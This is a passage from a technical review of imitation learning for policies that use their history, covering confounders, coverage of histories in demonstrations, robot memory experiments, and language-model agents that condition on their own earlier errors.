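Vuorio and colleagues' practical method avoids querying the expert but still requires access to the environment. The learner first explores, and a network learns to infer the hidden fact from the results. Since the explorer doesn't know the fact, its choices of action give no clue to it. The network then estimates the hidden fact in each expert recording, and a policy learns to imitate the expert given that estimate. In rollouts, the same network estimates the fact from the learner's own history. Vuorio and colleagues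 also prove that recordings alone can suffice, but only with infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length, in each of which the expert tries every action in every state infinitely often.

### When history cannot reveal the hidden fact

Some hidden facts cannot be inferred from anything the learner observes. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) considers a policy trained on drone footage of a motorway. The footage shows the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver could see. In the paper's simplified model, the traffic situation and the light each take the value 0 or 1, and the driver earns a reward of 1 by accelerating exactly when the two values match. The learner observes only the traffic situation, which gives no information about the light. Every policy with this input earns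 0.5 on average, including a perfect clone of the driver's average behaviour.

A proven test for whether a learner can match the expert on a single decision uses a causal graph of the task, which shows what influences what. The learner must observe a set of variables that accounts for every link between the action and the reward, except the effect of the action itself. If no such set exists, the graph alone cannot guarantee that a learner will match the expert. Imitation may still be possible in a particular case if the probabilities measured in the recordings provide the missing information.

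*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the test to several decisions in a row. In one example, a driver reacts to car horns, but the learner has no microphone. If the learner can see the cars in front, behind and to the side, it can work out when a horn would sound and match the driver perfectly. Without the side view, its expected reward is 0.5 whatever it does. In some other tasks, the learner can't avoid an early mistake, but a later action can keep that mistake from affecting the reward.

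These results concern the worst case. For each of four causal graphs, Kumor and colleagues generated 10,000 random models and cloned the expert using every available observation. The average difference from the expert's reward was below 0.3 percentage points in every graph, including the one that fails the test. In one graph, an extra observation raised the average difference from 0.04 to 0.13 points. So more information can make imitation worse even when the policy doesn't copy its own past actions, although the effect was small here.

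The on-policy guarantee is compatible with the impossibility results because it makes stronger assumptions about the hidden fact and establishes a weaker result. In the bandit, the learner can find the correct arm because it stays the same for the whole episode and keeps affecting the feedback. Memory can't help the learner infer the state of a tail light that changes at random and doesn't affect later observations. Zhang and colleagues also require the learner to match the expert's reward exactly, which is impossible in the bandit too, since the first pull is a guess. The on-policy learner matches the expert's reward only on average, over a long episode.

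A closed-loop test may not reveal that hidden information has misled a policy unless the test also varies the hidden conditions. In the maze with a hidden wind and a compass, Tagor and colleagues found that three methods other than plain cloning did about as well with the compass as without it while the wind followed the pattern in the demonstrations, and failed only when the wind changed. Latching, by contrast, appears as soon as the learner has to make its own first guess.

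### Hidden noise and the use of older history

The wind in the maze is a hidden influence that misleads the learner even though the expert does not know about it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot trying to fly a quadcopter straight in a persistent wind. A gust that pushes the aircraft right is still pushing it right at the next step, so the recordings make it look as if the pilot tends to steer right when the aircraft is already on the right.

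A small calculation shows the effect. Let $s_t$ be the distance from the intended line in metres, and suppose the pilot tries to correct half of it at each step. Each gust $u_t$ is independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and affects two successive movements:

$$a_t = -0.5\,s_t + u_t + u_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t.$$

The gust $u_{t-1}$ has affected both the current position and the current movement. Regressing the recorded movements on the recorded positions therefore gives a slope of −0.25 instead of −0.5, however much data there is, so a clone would correct only a quarter of each deviation. In the same wind, its mean squared distance from the line would be 8, twice the pilot's 4.

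Economists use instruments for this kind of problem. An instrument is a variable that changes the input for reasons unrelated to the hidden noise and affects the outcome only through the input. The aircraft's previous position $s_{t-1}$ qualifies here. It helps determine the current position, but it was fixed before the gust $u_{t-1}$ arrived.

If the aircraft was one metre to the right at the previous step, it is now 0.75 metres to the right on average, and its average movement is 0.375 metres to the left. The gusts that cause the bias average out because they are unrelated to the earlier position. Dividing −0.375 by 0.75 gives −0.5, the pilot's true correction. This method uses the past only for training, so the finished policy can still be memoryless.

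Swamy and colleagues developed two versions of this idea for neural networks. One uses a simulator to generate fresh current states from past ones, and the other uses only the recordings. Both outperformed behavioural cloning on three simulated control tasks with added noise, over four runs each. With enough data, they nearly matched the expert on two of the tasks. If the noise lasts longer, the method has to use an older state as the instrument, and the estimate becomes less reliable because an older state predicts the current one less well.

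A learner may face hidden noise and lack the expert's information at the same time. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline pricing. Experts know about seasonal demand, which the data leave out. Fluctuating costs that the experts don't know about add noise to the prices. The learner needs its history to infer the season, but the recent part of that history also contains the noise.

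Their method assumes that the noise is independent of its own value $k$ steps earlier. It uses the history up to that point, $h_{t-k}$, as an instrument and looks for a history-conditioned policy that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\right] = 0.$$

The policy's predictions must be right on average for every possible older history. In training, a model first learns to continue an older history by $k$ steps. The policy then learns to predict actions from these generated continuations, in which the noise no longer links the input to the recorded action.

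Shao and colleagues trained each method on 40 recordings of 500 steps. In the pricing task, behavioural cloning did little better than a random policy, with or without history. The earlier instrument method that works from recordings alone did better, but its policy had no memory and could not infer the season. The new method came closest to the expert. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, and at $k = 20$ it did about as well as the earlier method. The new method also earned the highest rewards on three simulated robots with a hidden, changing target speed.

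The method requires the noise to be added to the expert's action and to have an upper limit on how long it lasts. The data generally cannot confirm that limit. The method also doesn't remove the cause of latching. Without noise, it aims for the same policy that ordinary behavioural cloning learns from the full history, and that policy still treats its own past actions as the expert's.

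## Too few histories in the training data

Copying and latching each begin with a particular cue in the history, such as the previous action or the learner's own first guess. A history-conditioned policy can also fail for the more general reason that its rollouts produce histories unlike any in the demonstrations. Sobol Mark and colleagues regard this lack of coverage as the main obstacle to giving robot policies a memory. Agarwal and colleagues trained almost 200 policies to study the effects of longer contexts and found the obstacle much smaller than earlier studies had suggested.

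### How histories multiply

Sobol Mark and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to put two spoonfuls of sugar into a coffee. It may miss the sugar several times before it succeeds. A memoryless policy then receives an image much like those in the demonstrations, but a history-conditioned policy also receives the earlier misses, in a sequence that perhaps no operator recorded.

The number of possible histories grows quickly with the length of an episode. Suppose an episode consists of ten attempted grasps, each of which succeeds or fails. A memoryless policy has only two situations to learn, because the gripper is either full or empty after any attempt, whereas a policy with access to the whole episode can encounter $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns of success and failure.

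Suppose an operator who misses 5% of grasps records 200 demonstrations. The 2,000 recorded grasps include about 100 misses, which gives a memoryless policy plenty of examples of an empty gripper. But only about two of the 200 demonstrations contain three or more misses, and there are 968 possible patterns with that many misses. If the trained policy misses 30% of its grasps, 62% of its rollouts will have three or more misses.

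If each step has $k$ distinguishable observations, there are $k^H$ possible histories of length $H$, and for camera images $k$ is enormous. The demonstrations cover a narrow part of this space. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) describes them as mostly goal-directed behaviour by competent operators, whereas many of the robot behaviours it targets depend on previous attempts and failures.

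Learning theory gives a worst-case price for this growth. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) considers an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. With $|S|$ states, $T$ steps and $N$ demonstrations, behavioural cloning loses reward of the order of

$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N},$$

and no other method can do better in the worst case, even if it can query the expert while it acts. If every history counts as a state of its own, $|S|$ in the grasping example rises from 2 to 1,024, and the same guarantee takes 512 times as many demonstrations.

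In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) study experts whose own actions depend on what happened earlier. They prove that $(|S|-1)^{T-1}-1$ demonstrations can be too few to reproduce how often the expert earns each total reward. With three states and eleven steps, that is 1,023 demonstrations. The result holds even for a learner that knows the rewards and how the environment responds to every action.

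Two changes avoid the exponential growth. The policy's totals need only be close to the expert's, and the policy can use only the current state, the step number and the reward collected so far, rounded to a fixed precision. So a policy may need far less data if it keeps a small summary of the past that contains what matters for the task.

The worst-case results treat every history as unrelated to the others. A neural network can do better, because it may learn to respond the same way to two histories that differ only in an early missed grasp. The number of histories therefore indicates how much a policy has to generalise, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

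### Losing count in a rollout

Sobol Mark and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that types the password 1112134 on a grid of buttons whose positions change between episodes. After pressing a 1, the robot may have to press 1, 2 or 3 next, depending on how much of the password it has typed. The policies learned from 600 demonstrations and received the current images and four past frames, one second apart.

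The researchers trained a classifier to estimate the number of buttons pressed so far from a policy's internal features. On demonstrations the policy had not seen, the classifier was accurate whether the policy predicted chunks of 10 actions or of 50. On the policies' own rollouts, its error was 2.9 times as high with the long chunks and 7.2 times as high with the short ones, where it did little better than chance.

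In typing, too, shorter chunks greatly reduced the performance of the history-conditioned policy. They had little effect on a policy that received the true count as an input, so they mainly impaired the use of history. A policy that predicted 50 actions and executed only the first ten still did much better than one trained to predict ten. Much of the benefit of longer chunks must therefore come from what the network learns by predicting further ahead, not just from executing more actions before predicting again.

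To keep the count in the features, the researchers added a loss that trained the image encoder, the part of the network that turns images into features, to predict the true number of presses. The count became more accurate on unseen demonstrations, but in rollouts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven possible counts. The success rate, which on this task is the average share of digits typed correctly, fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

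Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the training data's coverage of histories, not the architecture or the training objective. They argue that the extra loss strengthened whatever cues predicted the count in skilled typing. The operator's usual timing, for example, would predict the count in those demonstrations but fail as soon as the robot hesitated or pressed a wrong button.

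The experiment does not establish the exact cause. Each policy produced its own rollouts, so the policy that typed worse also had to interpret more unusual histories, and its bad typing may partly explain its low accuracy. The researchers also did not add demonstrations with mistakes and corrections to this task, which would have tested the coverage explanation directly.

The researchers varied the amount of data on another task, in which a real robot swaps the mug in a coffee machine for a second mug. Either mug may start in the machine, and the robot has to remember which one did. With 200 demonstrations, a policy with plain history (past frames at regular intervals) succeeded in 5% of trials. As the data grew towards 900 demonstrations, its success rate first fell, then rose to match that of the researchers' own method, which stores only keyframes. They suggest that the first additions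 brought in more varied behaviour and so more ways to fail.

This result supports the coverage argument but also limits it. Nine hundred demonstrations were enough, even though they are a tiny fraction of the histories that two arms and two mugs can produce. The policy must have learned to ignore most of the differences between histories, which may be easier when the task depends on a single fact with two possible values.

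Extra data helped less in *Workspace Models*, which tested policies on the simple task where an agent moves along a line and sees its target only once. A policy with the full history succeeded less often when the task required a longer history, and its success rate seemed to level off even as the number of demonstrations grew.

### Longer contexts at three data sizes

Agarwal and colleagues varied the context length, the amount of data and the network on five simulated tasks. Three of the tasks need little or no memory. The researchers designed the other two, push-and-return and grasp-and-return, so that only memory could solve them:

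1. A block starts on one of two sides of the table.
2. The robot moves it to the centre.
3. The robot withdraws to a neutral position.
4. The robot moves the block back to the side where it started.

In push-and-return, the robot slides the block with a rod. In grasp-and-return, it picks up a brick with a gripper. For each task, the researchers trained with a number of demonstrations typical for a single-task policy, and also with half and double that number. The table shows how lengthening the context affected results with the best of their three network designs.

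| Task | Demonstrations | Longest context (steps) | Effect of a longer context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift (pick up a block) | 25, 50, 100 | 20 | no loss at any data size |
| Square (fit a nut on a rod) | 50, 100, 200 | 20 | lower success with 50, no significant loss with 200 |
| Push-T (push a T-shaped block into place) | 80, 160, 320 | 20 | lower success with 80, a smaller loss with more data |
| Push-and-return | 24, 48, 96 | 80 | lower success with 24, higher with 48 and 96 |
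| Grasp-and-return | 12, 24, 48 | 48 | higher success at every data size |

With 24 demonstrations of push-and-return, policies with a long context did worse than policies with a short one, even though a policy with a short context can only guess the side. With 48 demonstrations, the long-context policies did better. Grasp-and-return needed only 12 demonstrations.

The researchers attribute this difference to how much error each movement tolerates. A small error in pushing can turn the block and make the next push harder, while a gripper holds a brick even if it closes off-centre. In the grasp-and-return demonstrations, the gripper always closed on the exact middle of the brick. The long-context policies missed the middle by 1.2 to 1.4 centimetres on average and still succeeded.

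On the square task with 50 demonstrations, one of the researchers' network designs also showed the pattern Wen and colleagues had found in simpler robots. A longer context lowered the prediction error on both training and held-out demonstrations, but the policy succeeded less often.

In *WorldToken*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a mild version of this on 23 simulated kitchen tasks with 300 demonstrations each. Averaged over two training runs, the error on held-out demonstrations fell from 0.149 with one step of context to 0.138 with five and 0.132 with ten. Success rose from 47.2% with one step to 50.7% with five, then fell to 48.3% with ten.

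The policies trained with history nevertheless came to depend on it. When the researchers gave a policy trained with ten steps only the current one, it succeeded in 27.9% of trials, against 47.2% for policies trained without history. The tasks were nearly as solvable without history, so most of the loss came from removing an input the network had learned to depend on.

### How the network reads the past

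Earlier studies may have attributed problems to long histories that were really due to the weakness of a particular network. Agarwal and colleagues compared three diffusion policy designs that differ in how they use past observations when refining random numbers into actions.

- A U-Net with FiLM joins the features of all frames into one long vector, which scales and shifts the values inside a convolutional network.
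- A U-Net with cross-attention uses the same kind of convolutional network but keeps a separate entry for each time step and learns how much weight to give it.
- A diffusion transformer also keeps separate entries, but refines the actions with transformer layers.

On push-T, square and push-and-return, the diffusion transformer largely failed, and more data did not noticeably help. The two U-Nets, one using FiLM and the other cross-attention, performed about equally with short contexts. With long contexts and few demonstrations, the cross-attention version did better, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. A larger network does not explain the advantage. The FiLM version grows from 89 million to 235 million parameters as the context lengthens, while the cross-attention version stays at 151 million. When the researchers matched their sizes, the cross-attention version still did better at the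 smallest data size.

This is relevant to the disagreement because Sobol Mark and colleagues used a diffusion transformer. But a test on a shared task, the marshmallow task, makes the disagreement harder to explain. A robot must move exactly two handfuls of marshmallows from a large bowl to a smaller one and then press a button. The smaller bowl may already contain marshmallows, so the robot cannot tell from the current image how many handfuls it has added.

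In the original version, a policy with plain history succeeded in 25% of trials and a memoryless policy in 40%. The policy with history had learned from 250 demonstrations, some of which included missed grasps and retries. Agarwal and colleagues built their own version and trained on 100 demonstrations with a context of 92 consecutive steps. All three of their designs reached high success rates over 20 trials each, but the diffusion transformer often regrasped unnecessarily and bumped into the bowl.

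So the type of network cannot explain the whole difference on this task. The two groups used different robots, and the second robot signalled completion by reaching a platform of red blocks instead of pressing a button. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the different robots could account for the results. They also point out that a bowl full of marshmallows makes the task easier, because even a badly aimed grasp tends to catch something.

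Some features of their study favour long contexts. For the simulated tasks, they trained one policy per setting and reported the checkpoint that did best in rollouts. They suspect that choosing early checkpoints reduces overfitting when the context is long and there is little data, so selecting the best checkpoint may have helped the long-context policies most. In push-and-return, they also mirrored the demonstrations from each side to create matching ones for the other. Unlike ordinary data collection, this removes any accidental difference between left and right that a policy could mistake for the relevant fact.

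### Forgetting or fumbling?

The two groups agree that more data helps and that policies fail on histories outside their training data, but they disagree about what goes wrong. Sobol Mark and colleagues find that a policy loses track of the past during its rollouts, while Agarwal and colleagues find that it usually remembers the past but fails at moving the object.

The second finding rests on splitting each result in two. Manipulation completion is the share of rollouts in which the robot moves the block to the centre and then to either starting place. Contextual success is the share of those completed rollouts in which it chose the right place:

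$$\text{contextual success} = \frac{\text{task success}}{\text{manipulation completion}}.$$

If a robot completes 40 of 100 rollouts and picks the right side in 36 of those 40, its task success is 36% but its contextual success is 90%. The long-context policies had high contextual success at every data size, even with 24 demonstrations of push-and-return, which were too few for most of them to learn to complete the movements.

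The measure leaves out the 60 rollouts that the robot did not complete, which probably contain the most unusual histories. A policy that misinterprets the past whenever something goes wrong could still score 90% on the rollouts where nothing went wrong. Guessing would score 50%, because there are only two places. The password classifier has the opposite bias, since it counts every rollout, including those in which the robot can no longer succeed.

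The studies differ in much else besides:

| | Sobol Mark and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy has to remember | mostly a count or its progress through a task | mostly one of two starting places |
| Demonstrations per task | 200 to 900, often from several operators | 12 to 320, some of them scripted or mirrored |
| Past frames | 4 or 5, between 1 and 8 seconds apart | every frame in the context |
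| Network | diffusion transformer | mainly a U-Net with cross-attention |
| Test of memory | reading the count from features in all rollouts | choice of place in completed rollouts |

The most important difference is probably what the policy has to remember. A block's starting place is visible at the beginning of the episode, before the robot has made any mistakes, and it never changes. The policy has to update a count after each event, and its own behaviour produces those events. If a press or drop looks different from those in the demonstrations, the count may go wrong and stay wrong.

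*Workspace Models* sorted the failures of one type of plain-history policy on three simulated tasks into memory failures and control failures. When the robot had to drop exactly five cubes into a bowl where they disappeared from view, every failure was a memory failure. Every failure was a control failure when it had to find the balance point of a bar after one trial lift, and the failures were split evenly when it had to reopen the drawer in which another robot had put a cube. These are shares of failures, not failure rates, but they fit the idea that counting strains memory more than recalling a single fact does.

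The effect of frame spacing is less clear. Wide gaps can hide when the gripper let go of an object, which would favour the consecutive frames of Agarwal and colleagues. But *Workspace Models* reports that full histories without gaps produced no successes, and it used spaced frames for that reason. Its policy was a U-Net with FiLM, the design that Agarwal and colleagues found weaker with long contexts, so the network may have contributed to the failures.

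Memory failures and manipulation failures are also hard to tell apart. Policies with only four steps of context often failed to complete grasp-and-return, however many demonstrations they had. A gripper holding a brick looks the same on the way to the centre as on the way back, so the policy kept switching between the two movements. The arm jittered, reached unfamiliar positions and dropped or missed the brick. An observer who saw only the missed grasp would have blamed poor manipulation, though the cause was a lack of memory. Policies with the same short context had no such difficulty in push-and-return, where the rod is on a different side of the block in each direction.

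Conversely, an unfamiliar history can spoil a movement without erasing the relevant fact. The network uses the same input to choose a side and to position the gripper, and unfamiliar frames can disturb either. Sobol Mark and colleagues saw this on real robots, where their plain-history policies often missed grasps, stalled after opening a drawer or dropped objects outside the target. On the marshmallow task, the robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper. Bad manipulation is therefore compatible with the coverage argument, and the two groups' observations differ less than their conclusions.

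### Memory that works in some histories

Two later studies of policies with long or compressed memories found the same division as Agarwal and colleagues. *MemBodied* (2026) reports that when a robot had to return a block to its original pad, a memoryless policy chose the wrong pad in 37 of 50 rollouts. Adding a recurrent memory largely solved the recall problem, but some pads remained hard to reach reliably.

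Yang and colleagues tested a policy on a task with three coloured blocks. The robot swaps them in a fixed sequence, pressing a button after each swap, until they reach the target order. The demonstrations contain at most five swaps, and the current image doesn't always determine which swap comes next. With 32 steps of context, or about 8 seconds, the policy succeeded in 28 of 100 episodes. With 608 steps, or 146 seconds, it succeeded in 95. In most of the remaining failures, the robot placed a block badly and then stalled, rather than making a swap in the wrong order.

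They also let nine episodes continue after the blocks had reached their target. Five kept to the right sequence even after the earliest observations had dropped out of the context. The longest made 31 correct swaps in a row over 14 minutes. No demonstration contains such a history, so the policy had evidently learned a repeating cycle of three swaps that it could continue without having seen that exact history before. This is the clearest evidence against a literal reading of the coverage argument, although it comes from a few runs on a task with an unusually regular pattern.

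A policy can have a high success rate and still have an unreliable memory. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) examined Mem-0, a policy that returned a block to its original tray in all 20 ordinary episodes. They then built 64 pairs of histories. The two histories in each pair started with the block in different trays but ended with identical images, joint positions and instruction, so the policy could identify the right tray only from memory.

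Changing the history changed the policy's action in every pair, but the action led towards the right tray in only 72.9% of cases. The policy chose correctly for both histories under all three random seeds in just 20 of the 64 pairs. Most of the errors involved one of the four trays. The policy chose correctly 11.5% of the time for that tray and at least 86.5% of the time for each of the others. A wrong choice can go unnoticed in an ordinary episode, because the policy predicts again after each chunk and may correct itself.

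The constructed pairs do not show how often such decisions go wrong in normal use. In a separate set of 96 ordinary episodes, the researchers identified 86 decisions of this type. Of these, 52 were correct, 12 were wrong and 22 were too ambiguous to classify. Partway through ordinary episodes, the researchers also replaced the stored history with one from an episode with the opposite target. In all 48 continuations, Mem-0 took the block towards the target in the substituted history, so its memory controlled where the block went.

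## When a policy's own errors enter its memory

When a robot turns into the wrong corridor, its camera shows different images from then on. If the policy has a memory, the wrong turn also becomes part of the history it acts on. If that history makes another error more likely, the next error enters the history too, and the robot's actions can get steadily worse.

In an ordinary rollout, the world and the memory change together, so researchers cannot tell from a rising error rate which one is responsible. To separate them in a simulator, they save the state of the world at one moment, restart the same trained policy from it several times, and change only the memory the policy receives.

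### Clearing the memory of a lost robot

*MOON* (2026) applies this method to vision-and-language navigation, in which a simulated robot follows a written instruction through an unfamiliar building. The robot receives camera images and can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees left or right, or stop. The study used four existing policies without changing their parameters. Two store seven or eight frames sampled from the whole journey, one caches its recent steps in full, and one compresses older images more heavily than recent ones.

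Each policy attempted the same 600 episodes. A deviation began when the robot was more than two metres from the route in the instruction. From that point the researchers ran the policy twice, once with its full history and once with only the instruction and the current image. They did the same ten or more steps into each deviation, and about halfway through episodes that never deviated. The table gives success rates in per cent.

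| Where the policy restarted | Restarts | Full history | Cleared history |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the route | 1,465 | 76.0 | 48.3 |
| Start of a deviation | 915 | 13.7 | 28.6 |
| Ten or more steps into a deviation | 779 | 13.1 | 26.3 |

History helped all four policies on the route and hurt all four at the start of a deviation. To test whether images from the wrong corridor were misleading the policy, the researchers removed only what the robot had recorded since leaving the route, at the later restarts. Success rose from 13.1% to 16.3%, compared with 26.3% with no history, so most of the harm remained even when the memory covered only the journey before the deviation.

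### Length as a cue

The researchers then replaced the history with various substitutes at the same 779 restarts. The table shows how far the success rate with each substitute fell below the rate with a cleared history.

| History given to the policy | Percentage points below clearing |
|---|---|
| Full history | 13.2 |
| Full history in shuffled order | 13.0 |
| Equally long history from another scene | 12.5 |
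| History up to the start of the deviation | 10.0 |
| Equally long run of copies of the current image | 8.7 |
| Equal amount of visual noise | 7.7 |
| Last two steps only | 3.5 |

After a deviation, shuffled and swapped histories did almost as much harm as the real one. The content of the history made little difference, but a longer history did more harm. On the route, the same substitutions lowered success by 5 to 20 points, depending on the policy, so these networks do use the content of their history there.

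*MOON* suggests that the presence and length of the history are themselves a cue to the policy. In a demonstration, a long history usually means the expert is well along the right route, and a policy can learn to act as if the same were true of its own history, whatever images it contains. The noise result supports this, since meaningless input of the right length caused more than half of the harm. But a history made of noise is also unlike anything in the training data, and that alone could disturb the policy. The experiments changed the inputs of trained policies and did not retrain them on histories of different lengths, so this account of what they learned in training remains a hypothesis.

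The choice of restarts could also bias the results. Every deviation was a case where the policy had gone wrong with its full history, so almost any change of input might seem to help. The shuffled histories count against this explanation, because they also changed the input and success hardly changed. For restarts on the route, the bias runs the other way and may exaggerate how much the history helps.

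The policies' turning behaviour shows how the history affects them. The researchers looked at moments just after a forward step and recorded the percentage in which the next group of actions contained no turn. They compared this with the percentage for a program that knows the shortest path to the goal.

| Where the robot was | Shortest-path expert | Policy, full history | Policy, cleared history |
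|---|---|---|---|
| On the route | 31.0 | 49.5 | 20.4 |
| Start of a deviation | 1.9 | 48.1 | 10.9 |
| Ten or more steps into a deviation | 4.8 | 46.8 | 9.3 |

With a full history, the policies carried on without turning about half the time, whether or not they had left the route, while the expert almost always turned after a deviation. *MOON* calls this failure to turn behavioural inertia, and it resembles the behaviour of the cars that stayed stopped. Clearing the history made the policies turn more often both on and off the route, and on the route they then turned more often than the expert. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a general tendency to turn when the memory is empty, which happens to help a robot that is heading the wrong way.

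### An alarm and a recovery policy

Clearing the history helps only when the robot is off the route, so the robot needs a way to detect that it is lost. Even perfect detection would leave most deviations unsolved, because the policy failed both with and without its history at 65% of the 915 deviation starts.

From each of 320 starts where the policy had failed with its full history, the researchers sampled eight random rollouts with the history cleared and eight with it kept. At least one of the eight succeeded from 61.6% of the starts with the history cleared, compared with 30.3% with it kept. The cleared policies could often reach the goal, but not reliably on the first attempt.

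The system that gives *MOON* its name adds two small trained modules to a fifth navigation policy, which stays frozen:

1. A judge receives the instruction, up to nine frames, the last twelve actions and the actions that the policy is about to take. It estimates the odds that the robot is lost.
2. If the average of its last three estimates passes a threshold, the system clears the history. This happens at most once per episode.
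3. A recovery policy then controls the robot until the episode ends.

The researchers set the threshold so that about 10% of the episodes that would have succeeded anyway should trigger an alarm. They trained the recovery policy by reinforcement learning. From each alarm, they sampled eight attempts and rewarded those that reached the goal, with more reward for shorter paths. They then adjusted the policy to make the better attempts more likely.

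| System | Success on the R2R-CE benchmark (%) |
|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 63.8 |
| Clearing at random moments | 58.2 |
| Clearing at the alarm | 65.6 |
| Recovery policy at the alarm, history kept | 67.4 |
| Clearing and recovery policy at the alarm | 69.0 |
| Clearing and recovery policy at the true start of a deviation | 71.2 |

On a second benchmark, RxR-CE, the full system raised the success rate from 64.9% to 70.9%. Across the 1,839 episodes of R2R-CE, it turned 164 failures into successes and 68 successes into failures. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used results on the test episodes to choose among several thresholds.

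Clearing the history alone accounts for 1.8 of the 5.2 points gained on R2R-CE. The recovery policy did almost as well when it kept the old history, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers kept the history during both training and testing, the success rate reached 67.8% by the end of training, compared with 68.1% for the version that cleared it. So a policy can learn to cope with its own errors in the history if it trains on such histories. The frozen policy had already trained on some DAgger data, but clearing its history at the true start of each deviation still added 5.2 points.

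### Language models that continue their own mistakes

A language model first learns by predicting the next word of existing text, which is behavioural cloning with words as the actions. Developers then usually train it further, often with rewards for solving problems. When the model works on a long task, its own earlier outputs become part of its input, as a robot's past movements do.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether errors in that input cause further errors. They gave models a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common words. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If a model got each step right with constant probability $p$, the number of steps it could complete without a mistake with probability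 $s$ would be

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that is 99% accurate at every step would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake.

The longer input alone could explain the decline, so the researchers wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically count against later answers.

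With an error-free history, larger models were more accurate, and those with more than 200 billion parameters stayed close to perfect. Even their accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals in the history rose. The length of the history stayed the same, so the errors caused the drop, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect in the task. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, but showing a model only its most recent turns helped. Dropping the older turns is possible here because the latest total contains everything the model needs from them.

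Later work limits the conclusion about reasoning. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that failed solutions in the input made reasoning models more likely to make structurally similar errors, even when those solutions were labelled as wrong. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong answers earlier in a conversation lowered the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 40% in coding and 38% in mathematics. One likely difference is that each turn of the running sum is a new, easy calculation, whereas in these tests the earlier wrong answer was an attempt at the same problem the model had to solve.

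### Agents that repeat themselves

An agent that uses tools can get stuck by imitating its own recent behaviour. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of limiting history in eight simulated environments, including mazes, household tasks and online shopping. Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 on average with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. It reached 68.9 when the system let the history grow to twelve rounds and then cut it back to the latest round.

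As the history grew, the model paid more attention to its own earlier replies, especially to words at the same position as the one it was writing. This is consistent with the model imitating those replies, but it does not prove that the attention caused the lower scores. On the household and shopping tasks, however, GPT-4o-mini did better with its full history than with a cleared one, perhaps because it needed information from earlier rounds.

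*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower failure. It defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier call exactly and returns the same result, so the agent learns nothing from it. On CodeGym, a set of programming-style tasks that require many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks with its full history and in 57.3% when the system summarised older steps to save space. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro looped less, but with summaries it failed in 48% of runs with a loop and 12% of runs without one.

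Here, removing history made the repetition worse. The researchers copied 300 histories and deleted the record of the latest completed call from each copy. The agent repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it. Even so, in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its input.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) appears to report the opposite. It tested models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters that chose among four possible actions. When the input included a failed call and its error message, the probability of repeating that call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. About 83% of the effect remained when a neutral message replaced the error, so the effect came mainly from having the call's exact wording in the input.

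These results differ largely because the calls came from different sources. Gumaan made the failed calls by altering correct ones, and the models would rarely have written them on their own. Chen and colleagues deleted calls that the agent had chosen itself, and an agent in the same situation tends to make the same choice again. When Gumaan let models act freely, deleting the failed call and trying again also produced the highest number of exact repeats. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect and kept the useful information.

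Chen and colleagues used the loops as training data. They paired each repeated call with the first different, non-repeating action that the agent took later in the same run, and trained the model to prefer the later action. For Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of tasks with loops from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%, so loops in that model were more a sign of being stuck than the cause of failure. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

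### Errors that remain in the world

Clearing an agent's history does not undo the agent's actions. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that can return both the history and the files to an earlier point and add a short note about the failed attempt. They tested it with GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks.

| What the system restored or kept | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
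| Nothing restored, agent simply continues | 62.2 |
| History and files restored, note added | 87.8 |
| Files restored and note added, history left as it was | 65.9 |
| History restored and note added, files left as they were | 43.9 |
| History and files restored, no note | 51.2 |

Removing the failed attempt from the history improved performance by about 22 points, but only when the files were also restored to their earlier state and the agent kept a note of what had gone wrong. If either was missing, the agent did worse than if it had continued without removing the attempt.

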